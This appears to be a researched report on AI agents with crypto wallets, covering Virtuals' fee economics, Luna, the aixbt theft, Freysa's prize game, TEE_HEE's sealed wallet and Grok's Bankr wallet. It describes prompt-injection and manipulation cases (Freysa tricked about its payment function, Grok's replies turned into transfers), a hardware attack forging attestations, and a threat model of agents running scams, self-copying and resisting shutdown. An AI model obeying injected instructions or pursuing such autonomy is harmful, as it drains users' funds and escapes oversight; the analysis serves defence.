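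Virtuals also paired every agent token with VIRTUAL instead of dollars. People had to acquire VIRTUAL before they could buy any agent's token, so a popular agent created demand for the platform's token. The pairing exposed each agent's holders to VIRTUAL's price. If an agent token trades at 0.1 VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL falls from $4 to $2, the agent token falls from $0.40 to $0.20 without anyone selling it. VIRTUAL fell from a peak of $5.07 to $0.80 by December 2025, according to DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*, so an agent token that held its price in VIRTUAL throughout would have lost 84% of its dollar value.

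The promised co-ownership was mostly a plan. The platform was going to use agents' earnings to buy back and destroy tokens, which would benefit the remaining holders. The research firm Four Pillars wrote in late 2024 that neither the earning nor the treasury was working yet, and that most people were using Virtuals just to launch and trade tokens.

According to Yu and colleagues, Virtuals issued each agent as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on the blockchain, with a wallet attached. Under the technical standard Virtuals used, whoever owns the NFT controls the wallet. Buying the agent's ordinary tokens, even most of them, did not give anyone that control.

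### Who received the trading fee

Virtuals charged a 1% fee on trades. The platform kept the fee while a token was still on the launch curve. After the token graduated from the curve, the fee was earmarked for the agent's owner to cover the agent's future maintenance costs, according to Blockworks' *Virtuals*.

If people traded $10 million worth of a graduated token in a month, the fee under the terms of late 2024 would be $100,000, all of it meant for the agent's owner. Sellers pay the fee as well as buyers, so it would be the same whether the token's price doubled that month or fell by 90%. An owner could therefore make money from a token while its holders lost money, as long as people kept trading it.

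In practice, the platform kept the money at first. In a statement quoted in AMBCrypto's *VIRTUAL's value surge*, Virtuals said it had accrued 12,990,427.85 VIRTUAL from trading in graduated tokens since 16 October 2024. At a 1% fee, that implies about 1.3 billion VIRTUAL in trades over three months, more than the number in existence. The fees were worth between $38 million and $51 million at the prices reported that week.

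On 16 January 2025, Virtuals announced that it would spend the whole sum buying and destroying the agents' tokens over 30 days. This gave the remaining holders a larger share of each supply. Ismay (2025) reported in *What is the impact of large repurchases on Virtuals?* that the prices of several tokens rose by more than 20%. None of the money went towards the agents' running costs. Ismay suggests that Virtuals had little choice, because selling so much VIRTUAL could have started a panic that also lowered the prices of the agent tokens, and leaving it unspent might have meant a huge tax bill.

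In the buyback, aixbt's share was 882,000 VIRTUAL, or about $2.58 million, according to ChainCatcher's *Virtuals Protocol launches token buyback and burn plan*. That money came from a 1% fee on trades, so people had traded about 88 million VIRTUAL's worth of the token, or about $258 million at that day's price.

Virtuals changed the fee split on the same day and again later. The table applies each set of terms to the $100,000 in the example.

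| Terms | Agent's creator or owner | Apps that brought in the trades | Fund for the agent's token holders | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $100,000 (earmarked) | – | – | – |
| January 2025 | $30,000 | Up to $20,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Later | $70,000 | – | – | $30,000 |

The token holders' fund was a reserve for future governance decisions. The creator's share went straight to the wallet that had launched the agent, and that wallet normally belonged to a person or company. Under the later terms, according to Blockworks, the platform's 30% paid for incentives to use its marketplace for agents' services. None of the three arrangements required anyone to put money in a wallet that the agent could spend from.

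### What Luna paid for

Luna was famous before it had a token. In its *Monthly Update* (2024) for September, Virtuals Protocol wrote that it had created a girl band of three AI characters with more than 500,000 followers on TikTok. About 700 viewers sent gifts during each livestream. Luna was one of the three, so the company selling the launch platform had also created the platform's star agent.

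According to Solana Compass, Luna began controlling its own X account on 21 October 2024 and first tipped another user on 26 October. By then, Virtuals had added software that let the agent send tokens. In one campaign, Luna sent its own token, LUNA, to people who put a wallet address in their X profile. Four Pillars reports that the token's price rose dramatically once Luna could send tokens.

ChainCatcher reports that Luna also paid for work, offering a $500 prize for a graffiti challenge and commissioning STIX, an AI agent that makes images. Luna also started a pizza order for Jesse Pollak, who leads development of Base, the blockchain on which Virtuals runs. CryptoRank reports that another agent, Byte, placed the order using a crypto payment service.

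| Payment | Recipient | Recorded amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | X users who listed a wallet address | Various amounts of LUNA |
| Prize for a graffiti challenge | Human artists | $500 |
| Images | STIX, an AI agent | $1 each |
| Pizza | Jesse Pollak, through the agent Byte | $30 |

Apart from the tips, these are very small sums. Virtuals would have recovered the $500 prize from the 1% fee on $50,000 of trading on its launch curve. The tips cost the company even less in cash if they came from LUNA it already held. They also gave every recipient a reason to follow the token.

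In December 2024, Story Protocol, a blockchain project for intellectual property, hired Luna as an "intern" to run its X account. According to Blockmedia's *Story Protocol Hires AI Agent as Intern*, the job started on 21 December and lasted seven days. Story Protocol presented the pay of $1,000 a day as a salary of $365,000 a year, but the week's work came to $7,000. In *Squeeze AMA*, Story Protocol said that audience engagement had tripled. An AI intern on such a salary was news in itself, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the quality of Luna's posts and how much from curiosity about who was writing them.

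Solana Compass claims a much larger income for Luna, with fans soon tipping it about $1.2 million a month. With 700 people giving in each daily livestream, each would have had to give $57 on average. That seems too high for small gifts on TikTok, and the $1.2 million figure needs better evidence than a profile on a crypto website.

### Who set Luna's budget

Virtuals created the Luna character, wrote the software that let it make payments and decided when to switch that software on. It is less clear whether an employee also approved each payment. Four Pillars describes the transfers as autonomous, and checking hundreds of tiny tips by hand would have been tedious. But a marketing department would typically arrange a $500 prize or a week's employment with another company, even if the model came up with the idea.

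Spartan Group's *Advancing the Crypto Ecosystem with AI Agents* reports that Luna had a multi-party computation (MPC) wallet, whose key is divided into shares held on several machines. This design doesn't show who controlled the wallet, because a company can run enough of the machines itself to approve transactions, or program them to approve anything that fits its rules.

Later wallets on the Virtuals platform followed preset rules. According to Alchemy, which supplies the wallet software, Virtuals wanted to authorise specific actions, restrict payments to approved addresses and set limits, all "without any human stepping in". A person chooses the limits, and payments within them need no further approval. By 2026, managing an agent through the connection described in Base's *Virtuals Plugin* required a login that the human user had to approve.

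Luna may well have chosen whom to tip and triggered the transfer, which is more than Truth Terminal could do that month. But Luna was spending an allowance from a company that wanted people to see the spending.

Luna is still listed as active on QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, which displays a public register of agents. Its entry describes it as a "brand ambassador" that makes videos, images and slogans for people launching crypto tokens, and shows four pieces of feedback from three clients.

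### The loss from aixbt's wallet

The agent aixbt read crypto news and social media and posted opinions about tokens on X. Yu and colleagues class it as an adviser, not a trader, but it had a wallet with real money.

On 18 March 2025, that wallet sent about 55 ETH to a stranger. AI Incident Database's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025) values the loss at $106,200. The agent's operator, known as rxbt, said that an outsider had got into the agent's control dashboard and used it to make the agent send the money. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the team then paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The Block calls the account a "simulation wallet", though it held real ETH.

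The operator insisted that nobody had manipulated the AI and that "the AI and X account are fine". Marino and Juels instead describe the incident as a command injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that an agent acts on. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) combines the two accounts, describing unauthorised access to the dashboard followed by malicious prompts.

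If a stranger had talked the agent into paying through a public message on X, the fault would lie partly in the model's judgement. According to the operator, the instruction came through a channel reserved for the people in charge, and the model carried it out as it was built to do. The blockchain cannot confirm this version, and the operator had a reason to prefer it, since a gullible AI would have been worse for the token than a stolen login. It is still the more likely version, because pausing the dashboard and replacing the keys are sensible responses to a break-in but would do little to fix a gullible model.

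Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person started aixbt's transactions. The dashboard break-in partly answered this by showing that a person with the right login could order a payment and the agent would make it. The thief did not need the private key. Before the theft, rxbt and anyone else with access could have ordered payments the same way. The Block called aixbt "supposedly autonomous", and the operator's own explanation depends on the agent not being fully autonomous.

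The system also had nothing to stop $100,000 from going to an unfamiliar address. A daily limit, a list of approved recipients or a second signature could have blocked the transfer, and all three were common in crypto wallets by then.

The theft was small compared with the money that had passed through the token. Two months earlier, Virtuals had allocated about 24 times the stolen amount to buying and destroying aixbt's tokens. By 30 November 2025, according to Yu and colleagues, the agent had 421,080 token holders and $3,393 under management, less than one cent per holder. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes aixbt's current product as a research dashboard covering tokens, market stories and the movements of large traders.

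### How the wider market fared

Most of the more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals were simple. The platform's team told Yu and colleagues that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level", and that the agents that did well had founders with trading experience. Axelrod, one of the few Virtuals agents presented as trading with pooled money, reached a market capitalisation of $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

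No study has counted how many of those 17,000 agents are still running. The nearest evidence is Shen and colleagues' updated survey, which has data to 1 September 2026. They tracked 275 tokens related to AI agents from April 2025, and 195 of them (71%) were still trading 17 months later. But a token can trade long after its developers have left. For 364 projects with both a token and public code, the researchers therefore checked whether the token was worth more than $1 million and whether anyone had changed the code in the previous 180 days.

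| | Code changed recently | Code not changed recently |
|---|---|---|
| Token worth over $1 million | 120 | 50 |
| Token worth less | 107 | 87 |

Only a third passed both tests. The true share for agent tokens is probably lower, because projects that publish code are more likely to maintain it. The sample also includes the blockchains and computing networks that agents run on, which have lasted better. Among tokens for agents that trade or manage investments, the typical survivor kept 9% of its April 2025 value, though this figure comes from only a few projects.

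The total value of the 275 tokens fell much less than that, by 36%, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. The 80 that stopped trading accounted for only $236 million of the drop. People kept launching new tokens, and the wider 2026 sample has 979, with a median market capitalisation of $234,397, compared with $5.2 million for the 2025 group. The top 1% of tokens account for 58% of the value, and the top 10% account for 91%.

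Gains were just as concentrated among buyers. Of the Solana wallets that Yu and colleagues tracked, 62% had lost money by the end of February 2026 and 28% had made money. The top 1% of the profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, or 81% of all gains. They averaged about $700,000 each, compared with roughly $1,600 for the other profitable wallets.

Most losses were small. The median holder of the ai16z token was down $3.93, and the median holder of GOAT was down one cent. The method exaggerates how many people lost money, because it treats free tokens as purchases at that day's price. A $5 gift of tokens that became worthless counts as a $5 loss. One trader can also own many wallets. These problems don't account for the large gains at the top.

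Holding SOL would also have been a poor investment, but SOL fell less from its peak during the study (54%) than the agent tokens did on average (93%). The profit figures exclude Luna, aixbt and everything else on Virtuals, because people bought VIRTUAL for many agents at once and the researchers could not match each purchase to an agent.

### Virtuals after the boom

VIRTUAL was worth nearly $3.9 billion in January 2025, when Unchained put the whole Virtuals ecosystem at about $6 billion. By May 2026 its market capitalisation had fallen to $409 million. That was still about 90% of the combined value of the 13 agent projects compared in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Most of the projects' application tokens were worth less than $1 million. Virtuals' fees fell from $20.6 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $7 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to DefiLlama.

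Virtuals has since tried to earn more from the work that agents do. Its marketplace lets agents sell services to people and to one another, with a smart contract holding the payment until the job is done. Tiger Research describes a further move into robotics. A second way to launch a token pairs it with tokenised company shares instead of VIRTUAL. Coin Bureau warns that owning an agent's token still doesn't automatically mean owning the business behind it.

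By 7 October 2026, the agents had completed about 2.28 million jobs and brought in $4.08 million in total revenue, or $1.79 per job, according to the platform's own figures. The platform had collected $66 million in fees between October 2024 and December 2025, 16 times the agents' total revenue. Blockworks reports that 60% of what a customer pays for a job goes to the team behind the agent and 30% goes to buying back the agent's token.

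## Freysa and wallets that no person is meant to control

The thief who took 55 ETH from aixbt got in through a dashboard that people used to control the agent. A few months earlier, in late 2024, two projects had tried to build agents whose money no person could reach. Freysa was a game in which a language model decided whether to release a prize. TEE_HEE was an X account with a wallet, and its developers designed it so that they could not read its passwords or private key.

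### Freysa's first game

Freysa opened in November 2024 on the Base blockchain. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the model replied to each one and either handed over the prize pool or kept it. The developers published its instructions, under which sending the money would count as failure whatever anyone said. One player posed as a security auditor, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals.

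According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. Below the cap, the price of message number n in dollars was therefore:

10 × 1.0078^(n − 1)

At that rate the price doubles about every 89 messages. Players paid in ETH, and 70% of each fee went into the pool. The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's public code.

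On the 482nd attempt, a player known as p0pular.eth misled the model about what its payment function did, and the model released the whole pool of $47,316.05. By then 195 people had played. The last message cost $449.22, just under 1% of the prize, so it was worth sending for anyone who thought their chance of winning was better than 1 in 100.

These figures are slightly higher than the formula's predictions of about $420 for the last message and $53,000 in total fees, which would have made the prize about $40,000. A rise in ETH's dollar price during the game may explain part of the difference.

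The Block later interviewed Freysa by email, through its developers, for *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. According to the answers, half of the remaining 30% went back to the players and half would fund later games. Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained* adds that players got their refund in FAI, a token attached to the project.

The model had power over one decision, but it could not have kept the money. If nobody had won after 1,500 attempts, a timer would have started, and the game would have ended once people stopped sending messages. The last sender would have received a larger share of the pool, and the other players would have split the rest. So the developers had already decided that players would get the prize, and the model could affect only who got it and when.

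The rule against paying was also weaker than it sounds, because it was part of the text that the model read, like the players' messages, and nothing in the wallet enforced it. A block on payments in the wallet's code would have held however persuasive a player was, but then no player could have won the money.

People beat Freysa again in the next two games. The second game had a fee cap of $20 and paid $12,920, and a player won it in much the same way as the first game. In the third, which paid $20,843, the developers hid the model's instructions at first, and the winner had to get Freysa to say "I love you". According to Plisio, a smaller model now screens messages for manipulation before they reach Freysa.

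### How TEE_HEE's developers locked themselves out

Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a team at the Ethereum research company Flashbots, launched the AI agent TEE_HEE on 29 October 2024. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that the developers wanted to prove that no person was choosing the agent's posts. Truth Terminal could not prove this because a human approved its posts. A developer's promise to forget the agent's password would not be enough, since people cannot forget things on purpose. The developers therefore ran TEE_HEE in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor.

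The wallet was the easy part. The software generated a private key inside the sealed environment and never sent it out. The X account was harder because there are several ways to get back into one, such as resetting the password by email. The software closed them in this order:

1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to a new one generated inside the sealed environment.
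2. Using a simulated web browser, it logged in to X and changed that password too. It then linked the X account to the email account it had just secured.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every open session.
4. It obtained an access token, a credential that let it post without using the browser. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The email account had to come first because anyone who could still read its messages could have reset the X password, as hackers had probably done with Andy Ayrey's.

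The lock was set to last seven days. The software would then print the X account's credentials in a log so that the developers could recover the account or move it to a new AI. Nous Research does not say whether the wallet's key would also be released. If the key stayed inside the machine, shutting the machine down for good would have made anything in the wallet inaccessible.

### What an attestation proves

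To convince outsiders, the developers published an attestation, a statement that the processor signs about the software it is running. TEE_HEE's attestation contained a hash of that software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It also contained the name of the X account, details of the hardware's configuration and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel.

An outsider could check the attestation's signatures, compute the fingerprint of the published software and compare it with the one in the attestation. They would also have to read the code to make sure it changed the passwords and did not leak them. Because the software requested the attestation immediately after changing the account's password, a match was evidence that this code, running on a genuine Intel processor, had taken over the account.

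In practice, the check was harder. Phala developed dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE ran on, and its *TEE Meme Coin Community* says that the underlying operating system was not yet fully reproducible. Two people who built it from the same source code might therefore get different fingerprints. Outsiders could still inspect the finished system, but this takes more skill than comparing two fingerprints.

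One configuration file contained secrets, so the developers could not publish it. Phala's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the file named the right program without revealing the rest of its contents. Most of the account's followers presumably relied on others to check all this.

Even a perfect check of the sealed software would not have covered the language model. The software sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to language models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the requests faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could have replaced the model's answer with their own without changing the attestation. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that a trusted computer can show which website data came from, but not that the data is correct.

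Running the model inside the sealed machine as well would not show that its judgement was sound. Allen and colleagues note that there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor added during training, even with access to the model's weights. Freysa would still have given away the prize if it had run in a perfectly sealed machine, and an attestation would have confirmed only that the right software was running.

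Phala also claimed too much about a token called TEE, which somebody created about half an hour after the developers announced the agent. ChainCatcher reports that the token's market capitalisation approached $50 million within six hours. Nous Research stated that the agent was not affiliated with any token. Phala said the attestation made it easy to verify that there was no link, but the attestation could show at most that the agent's code did not create the token. It could not rule out that a developer, or a friend who knew about the launch, had created or bought the token, though there is no evidence of this.

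### Breaking the seal

Phala also wrote that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent. A year later, researchers showed that this was wrong for the type of system the agent used. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

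The processor encrypts data in memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to work out the secret key that certifies the processor's attestations. They could then sign false attestations for unprotected software. Chuang and colleagues report that this breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack.

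The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the technology is not designed to prevent such physical attacks. The encryption is built into the hardware, so a software update cannot fix it.

Nobody has shown that anyone attacked TEE_HEE this way, but its attestation now proves less than it seemed to in 2024, because a follower would also need to know where the machine was and who could open it. Some projects have started to verify that their processors are in a known cloud data centre. This makes tampering by the developer less likely, but users have to trust the cloud company instead.

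### Controls that people kept

By early 2025, Freysa's developers had also adopted a sealed design. onchainlu's *Freysa* describes an agent that generates its keys inside Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment and controls them for a fixed period. At the end of each period, a committee can update the software if enough of its members approve. The old copy checks the new one's attestation and passes on its memory, and the new copy generates fresh keys. It is unclear whether the first game used this design.

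onchainlu writes that even Freysa's creators cannot manipulate its core operations. That holds only between updates, since a large enough group on the committee could approve software that sends the money wherever they like. The table shows what people could still do in each project.

| Control | TEE_HEE in October 2024 | Freysa in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the code | The developers wrote it and could recover the X account after seven days | A committee approves updates |
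| Running and paying for the server | The developers could cut the power | Amazon hosts the sealed software and could stop hosting it |
| Supplying the model | OpenRouter passes requests to the model | People pay for access to outside services |
| Making the hardware | Intel | Amazon |
| Running the social platform | X | X |

TEE_HEE's developers could not edit the running copy but could publish a different version. Ecosyste.ms' *tee-he-he/err_err_ttyl* (2024) records a change to the public code on 7 November, two days after the account's credentials were due for release. To run new code, the developers would have had to start another copy, and followers would have had to check the attestation again.

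A social platform has power over an agent even without its passwords, which makes that power easy to overlook. In October 2025, X suspended Bankr, an AI agent that trades crypto on users' instructions, and restored it within hours, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025). Bankr was still suspended on the messaging service Telegram at that point. A suspension does not affect an agent's wallet, but it cuts the agent off from the audience that leads people to send it money.

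Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, which means acting on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which means resisting tampering, censorship and shutdown. Freysa's first game gave a model some intelligence autonomy by letting it decide whether an argument justified a payment, though it decided badly. TEE_HEE was an attempt at execution autonomy that achieved some protection against tampering but none against shutdown.

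### The case against giving agents crypto

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new ways for it to cause harm. They reason that blockchain payments are hard to stop or reverse, that the ledger does not record names, and that a smart contract can guarantee payment between parties who do not trust each other.

Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme in the form of a smart contract. Marino and Juels use it to illustrate three dangers:

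- **Autonomy:** nobody can remove the contract, so it may go on taking money from victims even after someone shuts down the agent.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to a particular agent, or to tell that an agent is behind it at all.
- **Automaticity:** the agent can use the proceeds to offer a reward for a crime. The contract pays automatically, so accomplices need not trust the agent or even know that it is a machine.

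They would treat the mere ability to use crypto as a dangerous capability, AI developers' term for a skill that could let a model do great harm. One reason is that a model could use money to buy the computing power it would need to run copies of itself. They also warn that withholding a wallet may not be enough, because a capable agent could learn to make its own.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that some controls remain. For example, exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can check identities, though a user can look for one with lax checks. Critics might say that these are familiar crypto crimes with a new kind of perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale than people, make different mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but it is less clear that the harm would be of a new kind.

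### The case for removing the custodian

Supporters of agents without custodians worry more about the people behind the agents. Nous Research argues that property is what its owner can independently defend, so an agent whose developer knows its passwords does not own anything. Whether or not a program can own things, removing the custodian helps the people dealing with it, because an operator who cannot reach the key cannot run off with the money, and outsiders can check which software is making the payments. Buyers of the ai16z token would have found such a check useful, since they had only the project's word for who was trading its treasury.

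The theft from aixbt, which Marino and Juels cite as a warning, partly supports the case for wallets that no person controls, since an agent with no control dashboard would not have had that weakness.

Sealing away Freysa's key would not have prevented its loss, because the model itself approved the payment. If a person had also needed to approve it, as with Truth Terminal, they would probably have noticed the trick. Giving an agent sole control of its wallet therefore protects the money from dishonest operators and stolen logins, but leaves no one to stop the agent from making a mistake.

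A fixed spending limit in the wallet's code would avoid some of this trade-off, because nobody would need to hold a spare key. If Freysa had been limited to paying out $1,000 a day, the same trick would have cost it about 2% of the pool on the first day, and the developers could then have paused the game. Marino and Juels recommend such limits, along with human approval for unusual payments and ways to disable harmful contracts. The last two measures require someone with the power to intervene, which a fully sealed agent is supposed to exclude.

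### How well the warnings fit

Freysa and TEE_HEE provide only limited evidence for the three dangers. Freysa's payment was irreversible, but it was the prize in a game whose rules the losing players had accepted. TEE_HEE ran on a single machine that its developers could unplug. Agents spread over many machines with different owners would be the hardest to stop, and neither project built one.

Both projects wanted publicity, so anonymity was not a problem. An attestation can help with the monitoring that Marino and Juels recommend by connecting an address to a known program, but nobody running a criminal agent would volunteer one.

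Freysa modestly supports the automaticity argument, since it attracted 195 strangers with a reward that a machine would hand out. But they had read public rules and may have trusted the developers to honour them, so Freysa is weaker evidence of whether people would work for an unknown agent.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes systems that earn enough to keep themselves running and expand without people, which it calls a near-term possibility. Such an agent could keep operating after its operator lost interest or disappeared. Freysa was well short of this in early 2025, when people still paid for its access to outside services and its plans for earning money were mostly undefined, according to onchainlu.

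### What the agents hold in 2026

There is no reliable public figure for what either agent holds in 2026. Freysa's early games were a poor way to build wealth because each paid out its prize pool. By February 2025, five games had paid players about $103,000.

Much larger sums went to the people and companies around it. PANews' *Eternis AI, the team behind Freysa AI, has raised $30 million* summarises a report by The Block (2025) that the company had raised that amount from Coinbase Ventures and others. The $30 million is about 290 times what the five games paid out. One investor, Selini Capital, confirmed that it had bought FAI tokens in a sale but would not confirm the total.

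The FAI token was worth about $221 million in February 2025. CoinGecko's *Freysa AI* lists it at $13.2 million in 2026, with the price 98% below its peak. Neither figure measures the agent's own holdings.

TEE_HEE posted its wallet address in its first message on X, so anyone can look up the balance. The ledger would not show whether the machine with the private key is still running, or whether anyone could still spend the money.

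## The wallet created for Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got a crypto wallet almost by accident, whereas TEE_HEE's developers worked hard to give an AI a wallet that no person could control. In March 2025 Grok answered a question on X about what to call a new token, and the crypto-trading agent Bankr automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. xAI had not set it up. Trading fees accumulated in the wallet, and by January 2026 it reportedly held more than $1 million. In May 2026 a stranger got 3 billion tokens out of it without logging in to Grok's account.

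### A token named by a chatbot

Musk had said in November 2023 that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency, but traders bought lookalike tokens anyway. Fortune (2023) reported that an existing token called XAI rose 175% when xAI announced Grok, before falling back.

mleejr, in *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, dates the opening of Grok's own X account to the evening of 6 March 2025. The writer is a keen promoter of the token that appeared hours later. Early on 7 March, a user called domin asked Grok to suggest a name and ticker for a token that Bankr could issue. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. In the reply, which ForkLog reproduces, it explained that the name was short and memorable and reflected "the bot's financial focus".

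People can give Bankr orders by tagging it in a public post. Other people came up with the idea for the token, and Grok supplied the name. Bankr's software treated Grok's reply as a request and issued the token through Clanker, a launch platform on the Base blockchain. At the time, Bankr issued tokens only for accounts that held 5 million of its own tokens, and Grok's new wallet did not have enough. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), someone from Bankr's community sent the missing tokens.

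Later accounts credited Grok with a larger role. *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), published by Privy, which supplies Bankr's logins and wallets, describes Grok as prompting Bankr to create a wallet for it and launching DRB to help pay off the US national debt. The reply ForkLog quoted does not mention that purpose. The team behind Base posted on 10 March that "AI is owning wallets, making markets, and generating revenue".

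DRB's market capitalisation reached $38 million within three days, according to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025). Users also got Grok to name 16 more tokens, none of which did nearly as well.

### How the fees reached Grok

Clanker puts the whole supply of a new token, 100 billion in DRB's case, into a liquidity pool and locks it there. The pool charges a 1% fee on every trade. According to *LpLockerv2*, a page of Clanker's technical documentation, Clanker takes 20% of the fees. The token's creator and the "interface", the service the creator used to request the token, share the other 80%.

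If Grok's wallet and Bankr equally split what remains of the fee after Clanker's share, a $1,000 purchase of DRB produces a $10 fee, with $4 going to Grok's wallet, $4 to Bankr and $2 to Clanker. The Block gives the creator's share as 0.25%, which would be $2.50 if it means 0.25% of the trade. Peaster reports $25 million of DRB trading in one day, which would have earned Grok's wallet between $62,500 and $100,000 at these two rates. With an equal split, Bankr would have earned as much from DRB as Grok's wallet did, and Bankr could spend its earnings.

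Buyers pay the fee in ETH and sellers pay it in DRB, so the wallet collected both. Whoever controlled the wallet could easily have sold the ETH, but selling the DRB would have brought in much less than its quoted value.

None of this required Grok to do anything further. Clanker's software lets anyone trigger a payout of accumulated fees, though only the token's admin can change who receives them. Bankr counted the account whose reply it had acted on as the token's creator, so DRB's fees went to Grok rather than to domin, the user who had asked the question.

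Bankr creates a wallet the first time an X account interacts with it, and the account's owner manages the wallet by logging in to Bankr's website through X. This lets people trade without learning about keys, but it also means that an account can acquire a wallet without its owner asking for one, and that the security of the money depends on the X login. Even mleejr, who was delighted by Grok's earnings, asked whether xAI would protect the account well enough if the balance grew into the millions.

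### When the wallet passed $1 million

Early reports gave the total fees the wallet had received, while later ones gave the value of what it still held. These figures differ because DRB's price kept changing.

| Date | Fees received | Value of holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | $200,000–270,000 | – | ForkLog |
| 13 March 2025 | Over $500,000 | – | The Block |
| 31 March 2025 | Nearly $1 million | – | mleejr |
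| 8 January 2026 | Over $1 million | About $735,000 | AlphaGrowth |
| 18 January 2026 | – | $1.26 million | Blockchain Trends |

The last figure comes from Blockchain Trends' *Grok AI Wallet on Base Hits $1.26M* (2026), a blog post that values 2.57 billion DRB at $874,000 and 116 ETH at $388,000. The blog is a weak source, but its quantities match those in AlphaGrowth's *Hey Bankr ft @mleejr & @grok $DRB* (2026), the transcript of an online discussion ten days earlier. In that discussion, mleejr said the wallet held almost 115 ETH and just over 2.5% of all DRB, which would then have cost about $350,000 to buy. Adding the ETH at the blog's price to that $350,000 gives the $735,000 in the table.

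The wallet therefore gained about half a million dollars in ten days, nearly all of it from a jump in DRB's price. A quick sale would probably have brought in less than the full $1.26 million, since the wallet's DRB was worth about 40% of a day's trading in the token.

The fee figures also suggest that most of the income arrived in the first month. Grok's share of the DRB supply grew from about 1.2% at the end of March 2025 to about 2.5% in January 2026, but the later tokens were apparently worth much less when they arrived.

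A Blockchain Trends post calls Grok an "independent DeFi actor" (DeFi means decentralised finance) but describes the income as passive. Grok did not choose to buy, sell or hold anything during those months, and Bankr was supposed to be ignoring its replies.

Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, recommended using the money to buy DRB and destroy the tokens, which would have benefited DRB's holders. In the January discussion, mleejr said the noble course for xAI was to leave the money alone until Grok could manage it responsibly. When mleejr asked Grok on X what it wanted to do with the money, Grok reportedly proposed donating to xAI's operation in Memphis.

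### The block on Grok's replies

Peaster reports that on 7 March 2025, later on the day DRB launched, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of the fees in its wallet. Deployer then announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok to safeguard its future income. "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds," he told The Block.

Ignoring Grok was a reasonable decision. xAI built Grok to answer strangers in public, and a good chatbot will translate, repeat or rephrase text for whoever asks. That is dangerous if another program treats every reply as an instruction from a wallet's owner. The decision didn't reduce the wallet's income, because the payouts didn't depend on Grok's replies. Within a week of the first loss, the wallet had received another $600,000 in fees.

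But the protection was a rule in Bankr's code. When Bankr's developers later rewrote their agent from scratch, they did not carry the rule over, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Bankr could then act on Grok's replies again. The change would not have been visible on the blockchain, because the wallet and its address stayed the same.

### The loss of May 2026

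On 4 May 2026, Bankr's software treated a public reply by Grok as a payment order and sent 3 billion DRB to a stranger's address. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* valued the tokens at about $174,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

The transfer probably took most of the wallet's DRB, because three billion was more than it had held in January. Those tokens would have been worth about $1 million at January's price. DRB had fallen by roughly 83% by the time of the transfer, which reduced the wallet's value by far more than the theft did.

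The recipient soon sold the tokens. DRB's price crashed and then returned to its usual level, according to *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K* (2026), which the exchange MEXC republished from the news site Cryptopolitan. Trading in DRB was very thin by then, so the seller may have received much less than $174,000.

Accounts of the recovery conflict. Deployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. The article on MEXC reports that Grok's wallet got everything back, in ETH and USDC, a dollar-pegged token. Deployer's figure is more credible because he was directly involved and people kept arguing about the missing 20%. Neither account makes clear whether the 80% refers to the tokens' value before the transfer or to what the seller got for them. If it refers to their value before the transfer, about $35,000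 was still missing, based on BeInCrypto's valuation.

CryptoSlate mentions reports that the recipient kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for reporting security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, disputed this and called it theft. It said that he had offered to return 80% only after the community found out who he was. The group had the better argument, because a researcher who wanted a bounty could have reported the flaw to Bankr without taking the money. But the recipient apparently returned the money because he had lost his anonymity, and a more careful thief might have stayed anonymous.

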